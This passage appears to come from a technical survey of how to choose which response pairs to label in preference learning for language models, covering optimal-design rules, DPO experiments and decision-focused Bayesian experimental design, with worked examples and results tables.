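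The result also depends on the two beliefs being independent. If people who like detail also tend to like sources, with a correlation of 0.8 between the weights, asking about the first pair cuts the variance of the weight on sources to 0.68, which makes it the better question even for the search engine. A developer therefore needs to know which responses the policy will choose between, and how preferences about other responses relate to preferences about those.

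### Rules that aim at the reward

When the reward is a weighted sum of features φ, a comparison *q* adds

$$I(q) = p(1-p)\, \Delta\phi(q)\, \Delta\phi(q)^\top$$

to the information matrix. Here *p* is the probability of one of the answers and Δφ is the difference in features. A comparison scores highly if the responses differ a lot and the answer is hard to predict.

*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses a D-optimal design to choose both the conversation and the annotator, because its goal is "global estimation of the reward parameter". It criticises some earlier designs for leaving out the factor *p*(1 − *p*), since a design without it may not be optimal.

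*Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024) chooses its whole batch before any labels arrive. It relies on a 1960 theorem by Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz, which shows that, for a linear model with equal noise, the design with the largest determinant also minimises the largest prediction variance in the pool, a criterion called G-optimality. With *d* features and *n* ratings, that largest variance is *d*/*n* times the noise variance. The guarantee covers every prediction in the pool equally, so in the search-engine example the method would still use labels on detail.

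Other rules choose comparisons one at a time, either by the posterior variance of the difference in reward or by information gain. In the two-feature example, they make the same choice as D-optimality because they also don't depend on which responses the policy will generate.

### Rules that aim at the policy

Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound on the policy gap. They assume that the reward is linear in *d* features, that people follow the logistic model, and that a planner can find a nearly optimal policy for any reward. Their gap has no KL penalty and is simply the lost reward. Their algorithm draws a plausible reward at random, plans a policy for it, and asks a person to compare a trajectory from this policy with one from the previous policy. After *T* comparisons, the gap is at most of the order

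$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa\, d^3}{T}},$$

leaving out logarithms. The number κ is the largest possible value of 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)). It is 4 if every comparison is a toss-up and about 150 if one option can lead by five units of reward.

The bound is far too loose to predict how many comparisons a developer will need for a language model. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for a version of LLaMA with seven billion parameters. Even with κ = 4, the formula gives about 27 trillion comparisons for a gap of 0.1, ignoring constant factors. Such results are more useful for comparing algorithms.

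Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also bound the regret, which here means the total shortfall of all the policies used while collecting data. They need a different version of the algorithm for this, because the version that guarantees a good final policy may use poor ones until then.

A third version combines the two traditions by generating trajectories from policies that could plausibly be best, then using D-optimal design to choose which pairs a person should label. In a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, with synthetic preferences, it reached the highest reward and used significantly fewer labels.

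A method can have a guarantee about the policy even if the score it uses to choose questions doesn't depend on the policy. According to *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), active preference optimisation selects prompts by the preference model's uncertainty, but still has a bound on policy error. If every reward difference is accurate, the policy will be good, but the developer may have paid for many labels that weren't needed to get that policy.

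Two recent methods choose comparisons using criteria tied more closely to the trained policy. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) measures error only along the directions in which the best policy's responses vary. Its two-step version of DPO takes part of its data from a G-optimal design that the developer can build before training. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) notes that developers often generate a few responses per prompt and label one pair or all of them. It proposes generating more responses and labelling only the pairs that should most improve the final DPO policy. Its theory assumes that the developer draws pairs independently and that the policy has a simple softmax form.

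Duelling-bandit rules were developed for a different problem, in which a system repeatedly shows someone two options and learns only which one they prefer. Many of these rules are designed to keep regret low, so they soon pair strong options with each other. This is sensible when the person answering is also a customer who has to use the options. A paid annotator isn't harmed by reading a bad response, but a regret-based rule still penalizes showing one.

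### Learning only which response is better

In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) aim for a reward model that correctly predicts which response is better in every pair in the pool. They reject both parameter information and the policy gap as objectives. They argue that D-optimal and G-optimal designs are poorly suited to their goal because these designs account for the width of each confidence interval but not its location.

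Suppose the estimated difference in reward is 3 ± 2 for one pair and 0.2 ± 0.5 for another. A rule based on width picks the first pair, although the first response is almost certainly better. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule subtracts the size of the estimate $\hat\Delta$ from the half-width *w* of the interval:

$$w - |\hat\Delta|.$$

The scores are −1 and 0.3, so the rule picks the second pair. They also derive a full design, which divides each pair's uncertainty by its distance from a tie.

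The reduction in labels can be large. Zhao and Jun consider *d* unrelated pairs. The reward difference is 1 for all but one pair, which has a small difference ε. A G-optimal rule keeps returning to every pair and needs on the order of *d*/ε² labels. Their greedy rule stops asking about the easy pairs and needs about *d* + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, these expressions equal 10,000 and 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

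They object to the policy gap because it depends only on finding the best response. A reward model that identifies the best of three responses has a gap of zero even if it ranks the other two wrongly. But correct rankings don't fully determine the best policy in RLHF either. In the example above, the first pair's difference could be anywhere from 1 to 5. If τ = 1 and both responses are equally likely under the reference policy, the best policy would write the better one between 73% and 99% of the time, depending on that difference. At τ = 0.1 the probability is above 99.9% throughout the range, so the size of the difference hardly matters.

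Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on a public collection of human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. They kept a small language model, Gemma 2, fixed and trained only a linear reward on top of it, adding 50 labels at a time. Across 50 random splits of the data, their rule predicted unseen human choices more accurately than five alternatives. D-optimal design did well at first and then improved little. Always asking about the comparison closest to a tie started slowly but nearly caught up.

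They also used each reward model to pick one of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and had two larger reward models score the picks. Their rule did better at all three budgets, but its lead over D-optimal design was smaller, and some of the confidence intervals included zero. They did not use the learned rewards to train a language model, and they describe the link between reward accuracy and the final model as an open question.

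### Pairs with a clear difference

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested rules for choosing which responses to compare by training models on the resulting labels. They had 30 open-weight language models answer the prompts in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. For each prompt, a rule picked two of the responses, and a large language model scored both for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well they followed instructions. They then used each rule's labels to train the same eight-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3, once by DPO and once as a reward model.

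The table gives gains over the untrained starting point. The first column of gains is an average over four benchmarks, which cover mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general preference. The second comes from RewardBench 2, a test for reward models. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.008 in the first column and 0.02 in the second as significant.

| Rule for picking the pair | Responses rated per prompt | DPO model | Reward model |
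|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax: most uncertain comparison | 2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling: two likely winners | 2 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB: a safe winner and its strongest rival | 2 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| MaxMin: best and worst after rating all | 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| DRTS: a likely winner and a likely loser | 2 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB: largest plausible gap | 2 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
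| DeltaQwen: a large model against a small one | 0 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

All three rules from the literature on duelling bandits produced worse DPO models than random selection. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB found good responses, as intended, but often paired one good response with another. InfoMax, which selects for information regardless of quality, produced no better DPO models. Its reward models were slightly better than those from random selection, but the difference was just short of significant.

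The two new rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, look for pairs of responses that differ greatly in quality. DPO produced better models from 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs than from 60,000 pairs chosen at random or by the duelling-bandit rules. Much of the gain came from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a language model judges the responses. When that benchmark is excluded, the average gains are 0.083 for DRTS, 0.067 for DeltaUCB and 0.036 for random selection, so the ranking is the same but the new rules have a smaller advantage. Reward models improved more gradually and needed about 40,000 labels to match those trained on a full dataset collected without active selection.

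The ranking also depends on the training method. Melikidze and colleagues repeated the test with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO. DRTS and DeltaUCB stayed among the best, but random selection and double Thompson sampling did much better than they had with DPO if the dataset was large. DeltaQwen did much worse. A developer who changes training methods may therefore need to choose new pairs.

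### A comparison is also a training example

DeltaQwen, which uses no ratings, had the highest average for DPO. It pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model and assumes that the larger model's response is better. The developer can predict these labels, so they carry almost no information, and neither information gain nor EVOI can explain why the pairs are useful.

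These pairs are useful because DPO learns from the responses as well as from the label, making the preferred response more likely and the other less likely. A reward model trained on the same pairs has to judge responses from other sources, which may be why reward models trained on DeltaQwen did so badly. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to DeltaQwen's lack of variety.

A short calculation shows why DPO and parameter estimation favour different pairs. Suppose the annotator picks the better response with probability *p*. When DPO begins, the policy equals the reference policy, and every label pushes it towards the chosen response with the same force, ½. Correct and incorrect labels partly cancel, so the average push towards the better response is

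$$\tfrac12\, p - \tfrac12\,(1 - p) = p - \tfrac12.$$

| Pair | Probability of a correct label | Information weight *p*(1 − *p*) | Average push towards the better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near tie | 0.55 | 0.248 | 0.05 |
| Clear difference | 0.95 | 0.048 | 0.45 |

For a given difference in features, the near tie has five times the information weight of the clear pair, while the clear pair gives nine times the useful push. As training continues, DPO pushes less on pairs it already predicts correctly, and with enough varied labels it could in theory reach the best policy from either kind of pair. But with a few thousand labels and a short training run, the early pushes matter a lot.

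This also reconciles Melikidze and colleagues' results with Zhao and Jun's preference for close calls. Zhao and Jun fit a linear reward, where a close call can determine a weight that affects thousands of other pairs, whereas Melikidze and colleagues train a network on each pair directly. Regret suits this kind of training even less, because it penalises the weak responses that DPO contrasts with the strong ones.

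### Random selection during online training

In online DPO, the model being trained writes the candidate responses. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether choosing among them helps. Its active rule first picks the prompts where the model's output is least predictable, then the pairs of responses with the largest difference in the model's implicit reward. The study compared this rule with random selection on four models with up to seven billion parameters, using datasets of 10,000 examples, 625 training steps and three random seeds.

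The largest model, Qwen2.5-7B, learned from labels from three versions of GPT-5. The same versions then judged how often its responses beat the starting model's.

| Judge | Win rate, random selection | Win rate, active selection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |

Active selection did worse in all three cases. It also took 181 seconds per round of questions and training, compared with nine for random selection. In other settings, neither rule was consistently better.

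This seems to contradict the success of large gaps in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, because the active rule also looks for large differences. One likely reason is that Melikidze and colleagues could pair a response from a strong model with one from a weak model, while Oh and colleagues had only responses from a single model. They argue that such responses are already close to what the model needs to learn from, so a random pair works well for training. The active rule also measured gaps with the policy's own implied reward, which may be a poor guide early in training. Oh and colleagues tested only this rule and no model above seven billion parameters.

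Active selection did help when training was unstable. On the harmlessness task with random selection, Gemma-2B's scores on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 percentage points when the judge was a reward model called Beaver, and by 12.4 points when it was a weaker reward model called DeBERTa. With active selection, the scores barely fell. Average win rates were also higher with active selection, but a few collapsed runs caused most of the difference, and three seeds are too few to tell how often runs collapse.

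One of these collapses shows that a selection rule could achieve a high win rate without producing a useful model. In a run with Beaver as judge, Gemma-2B's responses initially averaged 206 characters, but by step 500 all 16 sampled responses were empty. These still won more than 70% of comparisons with the starting model's responses.

### Separate pairs for questions and for training

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, provides the strongest evidence for choosing comparisons by uncertainty. The team trained a Gemma model with nine billion parameters and updated a separate reward model after every 64 labels. The reward model has 100 slightly different versions of its final layers, and each version estimates the probability that one response will beat another. The language model writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the method selects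 the pair for which these estimates vary most.

If half of the versions give a probability of 0.9 and half give 0.1, the variance is 0.16, and the answer will show which half is right. If they all give 0.5, the variance is zero, so the rule avoids known ties, unlike volume removal. When the model was asked to name the sentiment of a comment, its responses included "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The rule ranked that pair last and ranked "positive" against "Neutral" first. When the average probability is near one half, the variance is roughly proportional to the information the answer gives about the reward.

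With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched ordinary offline RLHF with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold gain in label efficiency at a million labels, but this extrapolates from runs with at most 200,000. Choosing which pairs to label accounts for only part of the tenfold gain. The offline method collected all its pairs from the starting model, while the new method updated the model continuously and added a small constant to each training signal to prevent a collapse late in training. An online version that chose pairs at random also did much better than the offline method, though not as well as the version that chose by uncertainty.

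InfoMax used a similar measure of uncertainty and failed with DPO, so the difference probably lies in what each method did with the labels. Besides the pairs they had asked about, Asghari and colleagues trained the policy on the responses that the updated reward model scored highest and lowest. They could therefore use uncertain pairs to improve the reward model and pairs with a large difference in score to improve the policy, whereas DPO has to use the same pairs for both purposes. They report that the methods they tried without a reward model were not competitive.

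Their rule also aims partly at the decision, even though its score measures information. All 16 candidates come from the current policy, so the pairs it selects reflect differences among responses the policy produces. In the two-feature example, a search engine's model would never produce two responses that differ in detail, so the useless pair would not be in the pool.

### Human labels and model labels

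None of these experiments trained a language model on people's answers to questions chosen by the rule. Melikidze and colleagues and Oh and colleagues used language models or reward models as judges. Asghari and colleagues simulated people with a larger reward model that had learned from human labels, and scored the final policies with the same simulator. Zhao and Jun used human labels, but only to train and test a reward.

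Simulated labels can make methods that rely on a response model look better than they would with human labels. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) draws each label from the logistic formula, using the scores that public reward models give to the two responses. Asghari and colleagues do the same with their simulator. The labels then have exactly the error pattern that the method assumes, and they all come from a single consistent reward. People's answers fit these assumptions less well. Zhou and Biyik also tested their methods on crowd-sourced human labels for control tasks, and suspect that those labels mix several people's preferences in a way that a model of one person cannot easily capture.

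Human error also affects which pairs are worth asking about. In the repeat test on chatbot answers, participants repeated their "much better" choices more often than their "slightly better" ones. This favours clear pairs when people supply the labels for DPO. A consistent judge model may give usable labels even for close pairs, though it can also make the same errors repeatedly.

How much a selection rule saves also depends on the price of a label. A model can often rate every response in the pool, so reducing the number of labels it provides saves little. MaxMin used ratings for all 30 responses per prompt and still trained a slightly worse DPO model than DRTS, which needed ratings for two. If the annotators are doctors or lawyers, three minutes of computing per round could cost less than even the few labels it might save.

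*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) offers a better way to test rules for choosing which comparisons language models should label. It compares random selection, entropy, D-optimality and criteria weighted by what the policy will use, and its preferred criterion also allows for the judges' biases. The paper also includes a baseline that ignores the judges. The main score is the policy's regret according to a reward fitted only to human feedback. A rule that efficiently learns a judge's quirks would therefore do poorly on this test, even though it would have a high win rate according to that judge.

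## When the assumed decision loss is right and when it is wrong

Most developers of language models cannot say exactly which decisions their labels will be used for, but an engineer estimating the length of a pendulum or a doctor setting a dose can specify the loss in advance. Researchers in such fields have measured how much a design gains by targeting the right loss, and a few have designed for one loss and scored the result with another.

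### Training the questions and the decision together

Planning a series of questions exactly means finding the best final action for every possible record of questions and answers. Rossa and colleagues avoid this in Action-BED by training two neural networks together. The query network reads the record so far and picks the next question. The action network reads the complete record *h* and picks the final action. Write $\pi_a$ for the rule that the action network follows. The method rests on the identity

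$$\mathbb{E}_h\Big[\min_{a}\, \mathbb{E}[\ell(a, \theta) \mid h]\Big] = \min_{\pi_a}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\pi_a(h), \theta)\big].$$

Computing the left side requires searching for the best action after each record, while computing the right side requires searching only once, for a good rule. The two sides are equal because an unrestricted rule can assign the best action to each record separately.

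In each round of training, the program draws parameter values from the prior and simulates a full series of questions and answers with the current query network. The action network then picks an action. The program computes the loss of that action under the drawn parameters and adjusts both networks to lower it. The program never has to compute a posterior. Usually the action network first trains alone on random questions, because its early mistakes would otherwise obscure the difference between good and bad questions.

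The method needs a simulator and a loss with a usable slope. Physical measurements change smoothly with the design, so the program can compute the slope through them. A person's choice between two options jumps from one answer to the other, so the program would need to estimate the slope differently, using the probability of each answer. Rossa and colleagues describe that variant, but their experiments involve physical systems and images, not people's preferences.

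### Designing for the wrong loss

In one test, the program applies a small torque to a simulated pendulum at each of 50 steps, observes the swing, and then estimates coefficients for gravity, damping and the response to torque. Rossa and colleagues trained one version for ordinary squared error and another for a weighted error, which multiplies the three squared errors by 0.1, 1 and 2. A second test used a double pendulum with four unknowns and weights of 1, 1, 2 and 3.

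The main baseline, deep adaptive design (DAD), trains its query network to maximise information about all the unknowns. The researchers then froze DAD's queries and trained an action network to minimise the loss that would be used to score it. Errors in the table are in thousandths for the single pendulum and ten-thousandths for the double pendulum.

| What the queries aimed at | Single, squared error | Single, weighted error | Double, squared error | Double, weighted error |
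|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 6.0 | 4.9 | 1.11 | 1.64 |
| Weighted error | 9.8 | 3.5 | 1.14 | 1.51 |
| Information (DAD) | 7.2 | 4.4 | 2.10 | 2.46 |
| Nothing (random) | 29.0 | 12.6 | 20.0 | 48.0 |

Designing for the right loss beat designing for information in all four columns. But on the single pendulum, designing for the weighted squared error when the goal was a small unweighted one gave an error of 9.8, worse than the 7.2 from a design that ignored the decision. Averaged over five training runs, the difference was larger, 13.3 against 7.7. On the double pendulum, the same mistake barely increased the error, which was still little more than half of DAD's.

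The weights probably explain much of this. The largest weight is 20 times the smallest on the single pendulum but only three times on the double pendulum. The published averages also show that the extra error lies in the gravity coefficient, which was given little weight. Squared errors cannot be negative, so the two averages for each design put limits on the error in this coefficient. It was at least 21 thousandths with the weighted design and at most about 11 thousandths with the ordinary one.

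This comparison is somewhat unfair to the wrong-loss design, because its action network had also trained for the wrong loss, while DAD's had trained for the right one. In theory that should make no difference here, because the best estimate of each coefficient is its posterior mean whatever the weights. But with a weight of 0.1, training corrects errors in the gravity coefficient only weakly. DAD's results allow a rough check, because the researchers trained several action networks on the same queries. The one trained for the weighted loss had an ordinary squared error of 7.3, compared with 7.2 for the one trained for the ordinary loss, so most of the rise to 9.8 probably came from the queries. The action network mattered more for the weighted error, which with DAD's queries was 5.0 after training for the ordinary loss and 4.4 after training for the weighted one.

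Rossa and colleagues separated the two networks more directly in another task, where the program takes 30 measurements to locate two hidden sources. They trained one version on squared error and another on a loss that adds the logarithm of the squared error, which strongly rewards shrinking errors that are already small. They then discarded the action networks and computed the estimate that minimizes expected squared error from the posterior, using three different approximations.

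| Queries | Squared error, in hundredths |
|---|---|
| Trained for squared error | 0.44 to 0.61 |
| Trained for the logarithmic loss | 1.3 to 2.3 |
| DAD | 3.5 to 3.9 |
| ALINE | 0.13 to 0.35 |

Even with the right final estimate, queries chosen for the wrong loss led to three to five times the error, though they still did better than DAD's. ALINE, which also trains its queries for information, beat both versions of Action-BED but used about two and a half times as much computation. On the pendulums, ALINE did far worse than DAD, which the researchers attribute to a greater need for planning ahead.

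Average error doesn't show how much the results varied between runs. With its own action network, the version trained for the logarithmic loss had a median error of 0.008 hundredths, compared with 0.27 for the version trained for squared error. In the worst 1% of runs, its error was at least 96 hundredths, compared with 5.8. Someone might prefer it if they can repeat a failed measurement, but not if they get only one attempt.

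### How much of the gain comes from the aim

DAD is designed to maximise information, but the version of Action-BED trained for the logarithmic loss collected slightly more information than DAD on the single pendulum and much more when locating sources. So DAD did not find the most informative queries, and some of Action-BED's lead comes from having an objective that is easier to optimise. On the double pendulum, DAD appeared to collect more information than the weighted design but produced worse estimates, so the choice of objective seems to matter there too.

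In a test with handwritten digits, the program looks at five small patches of an image and names the digit. Choosing queries for information about the whole image led to 81.8% accuracy, and choosing them for information about the digit led to 95.1%. Action-BED reached 97.4%. It used the log loss on the digit, so by the equivalence theorem its objective was also information about the digit. Most of the improvement therefore came from targeting the digit instead of the whole image, and the remaining 2.3 points came from a better method of pursuing the same objective.

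Network details can also affect such comparisons. In *TestBED*, a software toolkit and benchmark from the same Oxford department, Kerrigan, Hedman and colleagues (2026) found that results depend to a surprising degree on whether the query network receives an encoding of the time step. Rossa and colleagues gave DAD and Action-BED the same architecture, including this encoding for the pendulum problems. Action-BED still did better on the task losses when they repeated the tests with smaller networks.

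### One day to count infections, one hour to draw blood

Go and colleagues' program chooses only one measurement, but the decision that follows is more realistic. In their epidemic model, a health authority counts infections on one day out of 15, then sets the cheapest quarantine rates that keep a 90% probability that the outbreak shrinks. In their drug model, a doctor takes one blood sample within 24 hours, then sets the lowest dose that gives enough exposure and has an 80% probability of staying below a toxic peak.

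| | Most informative time | Nearly best times for the decision | Time their method picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | Day 5 | Days 7 to 11 | Day 10 |
| Drug | Hour 17 | Hours 15 to 23 | Hour 22 |

The most informative day for the epidemic is outside the range of days that are good for the decision, but the most informative hour for the drug is within its good range, although sampling at hour 22 or 23 generally allowed a lower dose. A wide range is useful because a clinic can rarely guarantee the exact hour of a sample.

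The cost estimates behind these ranges are rough. For each measurement time, the researchers simulated 500 outcomes, with only 40 posterior draws for each. When no quarantine policy or dose met the requirement, they used the average cost of the cases where one did. This may underestimate the cost of measuring on a day that often leaves the authority without an acceptable policy.

### Small errors in the loss

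Suppose the designer has the right menu but gets the payoffs slightly wrong. Let ℓ be the true loss and $\tilde\ell$ the assumed one, and suppose they never differ by more than ε, whatever the action and whoever the user. After any answer, the expected loss of each action is then off by at most ε. The smallest expected loss is also off by at most ε, because the best action under either loss costs at most ε more under the other. Averaging over the answers, the Bayes risk of every query is off by at most ε:

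$$\big|\text{BR}(q) - \widetilde{\text{BR}}(q)\big| \le \varepsilon.$$

Let $\tilde q$ be the best query under the assumed loss and $q^*$ the best under the true one. Then

$$\text{BR}(\tilde q) \;\le\; \widetilde{\text{BR}}(\tilde q) + \varepsilon \;\le\; \widetilde{\text{BR}}(q^*) + \varepsilon \;\le\; \text{BR}(q^*) + 2\varepsilon.$$

The outer steps use the bound above, and the middle one holds because $\tilde q$ is the best query under the assumed loss. Using the wrong loss to choose the query therefore raises the true loss by at most 2ε. The same limit holds for a whole plan of questions. It also holds if the system uses the wrong loss to pick its final action, since that action's true loss exceeds its assumed loss by at most ε.

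In general, the loss can't be limited to less than 2ε. Two questions may look equally good to the designer but lead to different purchases. If the designer overrates everything bought after the first question by ε and underrates everything bought after the second by ε, asking the first can lose 2ε.

In the heater example, if the assumed payoffs are within 0.1 of the true ones, the chosen question is guaranteed to have a value within 0.2 of the best. But the safety question is worth only 1.2, so if the payoffs may be off by 0.6 or more, even a worthless question would satisfy the guarantee.

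A similar argument applies when the true and assumed losses differ by a factor instead of an amount. If the true loss is never negative and always lies between *m* and *M* times the assumed one, the true risk of the chosen query is at most *M*/*m* times the smallest possible. For perfectly trained networks, the pendulum weights would limit this factor to 20 on the single pendulum and 3 on the double pendulum. The actual factors were 1.6 and 1.03.

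Even a large error in the loss may leave the choice of question unchanged. Suppose a nursery's thermostat does more harm when it is set too high than too low. A standard way to express this is the Linex loss. For an ideal temperature *z* and a setting *b*, it is

$$\ell(b, z) = e^{\alpha(b - z)} - \alpha(b - z) - 1.$$

With α = 1, the loss is 16.1 for a setting three degrees too high and 2.0 for one three degrees too low. If the belief about *z* is Gaussian with variance σ², the best setting is $\alpha\sigma^2/2$ below the mean, and its expected loss is $\alpha^2\sigma^2/2$. This is proportional to the variance, which is also the uncertainty measure for squared error, so an assistant that assumes squared error would ask the same questions, at least while its beliefs stay Gaussian. It would set the thermostat too high, but the designer can correct the setting after the answers are in.

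When beliefs are skewed, squared error and Linex loss can favour different questions. Huang, Bickford Smith and Rainforth (2026), in *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning*, compared the two on the same task and report worse results when the rule for collecting data assumes the wrong one. They also give designers a quick way to check whether the choice of loss changes which question is best. For a broad family of losses, including these two and the log loss, the best action comes directly from a weighted average under the posterior, so a program can rescore its questions under another loss without searching again for the best action.

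### A changed menu

The 2ε bound compares payoffs for items on the same menu, so it does not apply if the user chooses from a different menu.

Suppose the assistant in the heater shop may ask one question now and make the purchase next week. With probability *p*, the user will want a different item by then, which comes only in red or blue. It is worth 10 in the user's favourite colour and 0 in the other. Otherwise, the choice is between the two white heaters, as before. The assistant will know whether it is buying a heater or the other item before it has to choose.

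The safety answer helps only with the heaters, so it is worth 1.2(1 − *p*). Without the colour answer, the assistant would pick the right colour half the time, for an average of 5. With it, the assistant always gets 10, so the colour question is worth 5*p*. The two are equal when

$$1.2(1 - p) = 5p, \qquad p = \frac{1.2}{6.2} \approx 0.19.$$

| Probability of the coloured item | Value of the safety question | Value of the colour question |
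|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 0.50 |
| 0.194 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 0.84 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 5.00 |

If an assistant assumes the old menu, it always asks about safety. The resulting loss is 1.9 at *p* = 0.5 and 5 at *p* = 1. The loss from the opposite mistake, asking about colour when only white heaters are on sale, is 1.2.

Information gain picks the colour question whatever *p* is. That question is better only when *p* is above 0.19, and even then the rule is right only by luck, because it ignores how much the right colour is worth. If the right colour were worth 1 instead of 10, the colour question would be better only when *p* was above 0.71, but information gain would still pick it every time.

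### Why the error can stay hidden

A user's answers can often reveal a mistaken response model, but they cannot reveal a mistaken loss. If the model predicts that a user will choose A nine times out of ten and the user keeps choosing B, the designer has reason to doubt the model. The loss does not appear in the response model or in Bayes' rule, so changing it does not change the probability of any answer, and no answer can be evidence against it.

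The assistant also stops collecting the information it would need. Go and colleagues prove a version of this for their method, which improves a measurement by following the slope of the expected cost. The measurement affects the cost only through the information it provides about the parameters. If the requirements on the decision do not depend on some direction in parameter space, the slope of the cost in that direction is zero, and learning about it does not change the expected cost. They present this as an advantage, which it is when the loss is right. But if the loss wrongly omits a feature, the assistant has no reason to ask about it and will learn about it only by accident, for example if users who worry about safety also tend to prefer red.

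Stopping early is a more likely mistake than asking in the wrong order. In the shop, once the user has answered the safety question, every other question has zero value under the assumed menu, so the assistant stops, however small the penalty for asking another. If each question reduces the payoff by 0.1, asking about colour is worthwhile when the coloured item has a probability above 2%. An assistant that could ask two questions would therefore go wrong at a probability of 3%, while one limited to a single question goes wrong only above 19%. The assistant couldn't detect the mistake from its own estimates, because it would expect a payoff of 9.2 and no gain from asking more.

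More answers of the same kind may not help, though in some cases they do. Abraham and Cadre (2004), in *Asymptotic global robustness in Bayesian decision theory*, study someone who acts on a convenient loss when the true one could be any member of a known class. In one example, the convenient loss is squared error, and the true loss may be steeper on either side, within fixed limits. The largest possible regret shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* as the number of observations *n* grows. Under every loss in this class, the best estimate is the true value, so the differences between the losses stop mattering when the true value becomes clear.

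In their other example, the losses disagree even when the facts are known. A dam costs 10 per metre of height, and a flood costs 100 for each metre by which the water rises above it. If peak water levels follow an exponential distribution with rate σ, the expected cost of a dam *d* metres high is

$$\ell_0(\sigma, d) = 10d + \frac{100}{\sigma}\, e^{-\sigma d}.$$

The true cost may differ from this formula, by up to half in either direction for very low or very high dams. After 100 simulated observations, the best height was 4.5 metres under the convenient loss, but could be from 2.7 to 7.7 metres under the other losses. Building to 4.5 metres could cost up to 19.5 more than necessary, and Abraham and Cadre show that this figure would stay at about 20 with further observations. With the rate known exactly, the total expected cost at the chosen height is about 66, so the possible excess is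 nearly a third of the total. Reducing it would require learning more about costs instead of water levels.

### Averaging over several losses

A designer who can list the possible decisions and give each a probability $w_j$ can average the value of a question over them:

$$\text{value}(q) = \sum_j w_j\, \text{EVOI}_j(q).$$

The table for the changed menu follows this rule, with the two purchases as the possible decisions. The formula applies if the system can tell which decision it faces when it acts. If it can't, the designer should average the losses before working out the best action, which may change the result.

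Suppose the assistant is equally likely to be in the original heater shop or the one where heater A is dangerous (worth −90 to a user with a safety need). If it will know which shop it is in before buying, the safety question is worth the average of its earlier values, 1.2 and 3.2, which is 2.2. If it won't know, heater A is worth an average of −45 to a user with a need, so the assistant would always buy B without an answer, and the question is worth 3.2. Doubt about the payoffs makes the question more valuable here because the purchase the assistant would make without an answer is worse on average.

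Averaging over a short list of possible decisions takes little computation, and the probabilities don't need to be exact. In the changed-menu example, any estimate of *p* above 0.19 leads to the same question. But a decision missing from the list gets a probability of zero, so the assistant still ignores it when choosing questions.

The assistant could also ask which purchase is coming. It would then ask about safety for the heaters and about colour for the other item, for an average gain of 1.2(1 − *p*) + 5*p*. Compared with choosing one question without knowing the purchase, this adds the smaller of the two values in each row of the table. The added value is largest, at 0.97, where the two questions are equally valuable. Asking "What else might you be buying?" can therefore be worth nearly as much as asking about preferences.

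### Preparing for the worst

Someone unwilling to assign probabilities to the two purchases can choose the question with the best worst case, but has to decide what to measure. If they measure average payoff, the worst case is 5 after a safety question (when the coloured item comes up) and 8 after a colour question (when the heaters come up), so the colour question is better by that measure.

Adding 10 to the value of the coloured item in both colours changes neither anybody's preferences nor the value of either question. But the lowest average payoff is then 9.2 after the safety question and 8 after the colour question, so the rule switches to safety. Minimising the largest regret avoids this problem because adding 10 leaves every regret unchanged. It selects the colour question in both cases, since the largest regret is 1.2 after the colour question and 5 after the safety question. Its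 weakness is that it would still select the colour question if the coloured item had one chance in a thousand of coming up.

Harikumar, Katt and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty*, use the worst case to protect a medical decision. A doctor has to choose a treatment for a new patient and can look up how some earlier patients fared. The new patient's condition, such as a cholesterol reading, may shift by up to ε after the choice. If $U_d(x)$ is the outcome of treatment *d* at reading *x*, they rate the treatment by its worst outcome within that range:

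$$V_d(x; \varepsilon) = \min_{|x' - x| \le \varepsilon} U_d(x').$$

A treatment worth 10 at today's reading but 2 at a slightly higher one then ranks below a treatment worth 7 across the whole range. The program looks up the earlier patient whose outcome should be most useful for identifying the treatment with the highest *V*.

On synthetic data with three treatments, this rule did better under shifts than five others. One of those five targeted the best treatment at the exact reading. It was the most accurate rule when readings did not move, but its performance collapsed when they moved by up to 0.3. Protecting against shifts therefore loses some accuracy when there are none. How well the protection works also depends on guessing the size of the shift. The version built for small shifts did best in tests with small shifts, while versions built for 0.3 or 0.5 did best with shifts of up to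 0.3. On data from patients with osteoarthritis, a joint disease, the method got worse when ε was set to 20, because a range that wide makes every treatment look bad.

This addresses only part of the problem of a wrong loss. Harikumar and colleagues assume that an expert can name the variables that may shift, but a designer with the wrong menu does not know what is missing from it. Their score also measures information about which treatment is safest, regardless of how much safer it is, so their method may use queries to distinguish between treatments that are almost equally safe.

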